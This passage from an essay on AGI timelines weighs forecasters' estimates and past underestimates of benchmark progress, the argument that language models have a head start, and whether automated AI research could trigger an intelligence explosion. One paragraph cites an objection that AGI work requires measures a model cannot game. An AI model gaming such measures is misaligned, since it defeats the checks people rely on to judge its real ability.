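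The ten-year gap between Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 is misleading in the opposite direction, because the dates are for different events. Full automation presumably includes physical work and requires companies to put AI to use, but AI could match the best experts without either. Erdil and Kokotajlo can be compared more directly because they gave probabilities for the same event. Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so a single result four times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as if it isn't would raise Erdil's estimate to 50%. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo don't consider their difference very large.

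In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there. Erdil accepts much of what is claimed about direction and mainly disputes the claims about speed. Uneven scores are better evidence about direction than about speed, since one profile shows only where models are now.

Past forecasts are some evidence of how fast AI is improving. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

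Todd was more optimistic than most but still predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd explains this partly by saying that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so a guess somewhere between the old trend and the new one seemed reasonable.

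Moving every forecast earlier by the same amount would be a mistake, because the largest errors were about mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Company revenue did grow faster than superforecasters expected, so the errors weren't confined to benchmarks. But the record is much better evidence that people underestimate models' strengths than that they underestimate how quickly the weakest abilities improve, and an estimate like Legg's depends on the weakest abilities.

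### Testing the head-start argument

According to the head-start argument, if only scattered gaps remain in language models' abilities, filling them should be a faster route to AGI than discovering the brain's learning algorithms and starting from scratch, because the models can already do so much.

The profile strongly supports the premise that language models already have many of the abilities general intelligence requires. Models can finish a week's software work and prove famous theorems, and any new system would need to acquire the abilities involved. The profile gives only mixed support to the premise that the remaining gaps are scattered. Many separate failures have disappeared, but learning a job and judging which research matters are large abilities that many kinds of work depend on, and nobody has shown that more training of the current kind will produce them.

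The argument also assumes that filling the gaps will take less time than discovering the brain's algorithms and training a system with them, which the profile can't show. That training might be quick. If a person needs 20 years to reach university level, a machine that learned in the same way but 100 times faster would need about two and a half months. Real experience can't always be sped up that much, but a large lead in abilities could still amount to very little time once somebody had the algorithms. Most of the head start therefore exists because nobody has them yet, and we don't know how long that will last.

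Language models might themselves shorten the time until general intelligence arrives. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic have warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. A model wouldn't have to be good at everything to set this off. For example, a model that is very bad at laundry could still discover a learning method that a later system would use to become good at it.

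Patel gives a reason to think models' existing strengths might be enough. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, dates from 2017. According to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, someone could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as useful. If so, the invention depended largely on combining known ideas. The transformer also proved useful far beyond translation, its original purpose, including for generating text and images.

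Cindy Wu objected that improving a score is the easy part, and that most of the work in making AGI is turning vague goals into measures a model can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

Wu's objection is stronger than this reply suggests. GPT-6 Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, yet neither it nor its successor met Epoch's standard for staff. A research model set to maximise skill at new games could have reached that goal without fixing the weaknesses that kept both models below Epoch's standard. Epoch's tests also revealed poor judgement in research itself. Running thousands of experiments can make up for that only if a good measure is used to choose the best result.

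Still, one important discovery could change the estimates a lot. In the three-ability example, suppose one of the two stronger abilities is AI research and it reaches 90 after three years. If that raised the weakest ability's gain from 5 to 15 points a year, the weakest ability would reach 80 after 4.7 years instead of eight.

The choice between the two readings would also matter less for estimating when AGI will arrive. In the earlier illustration, AGI had a 15% chance of arriving within five years if the different-competence reading was right. If the possibility that models find the missing algorithm raised this to 35%, the overall chance would be 42.5% if the two readings were equally likely, and about 46% if the near-general reading were three times as likely as the other.
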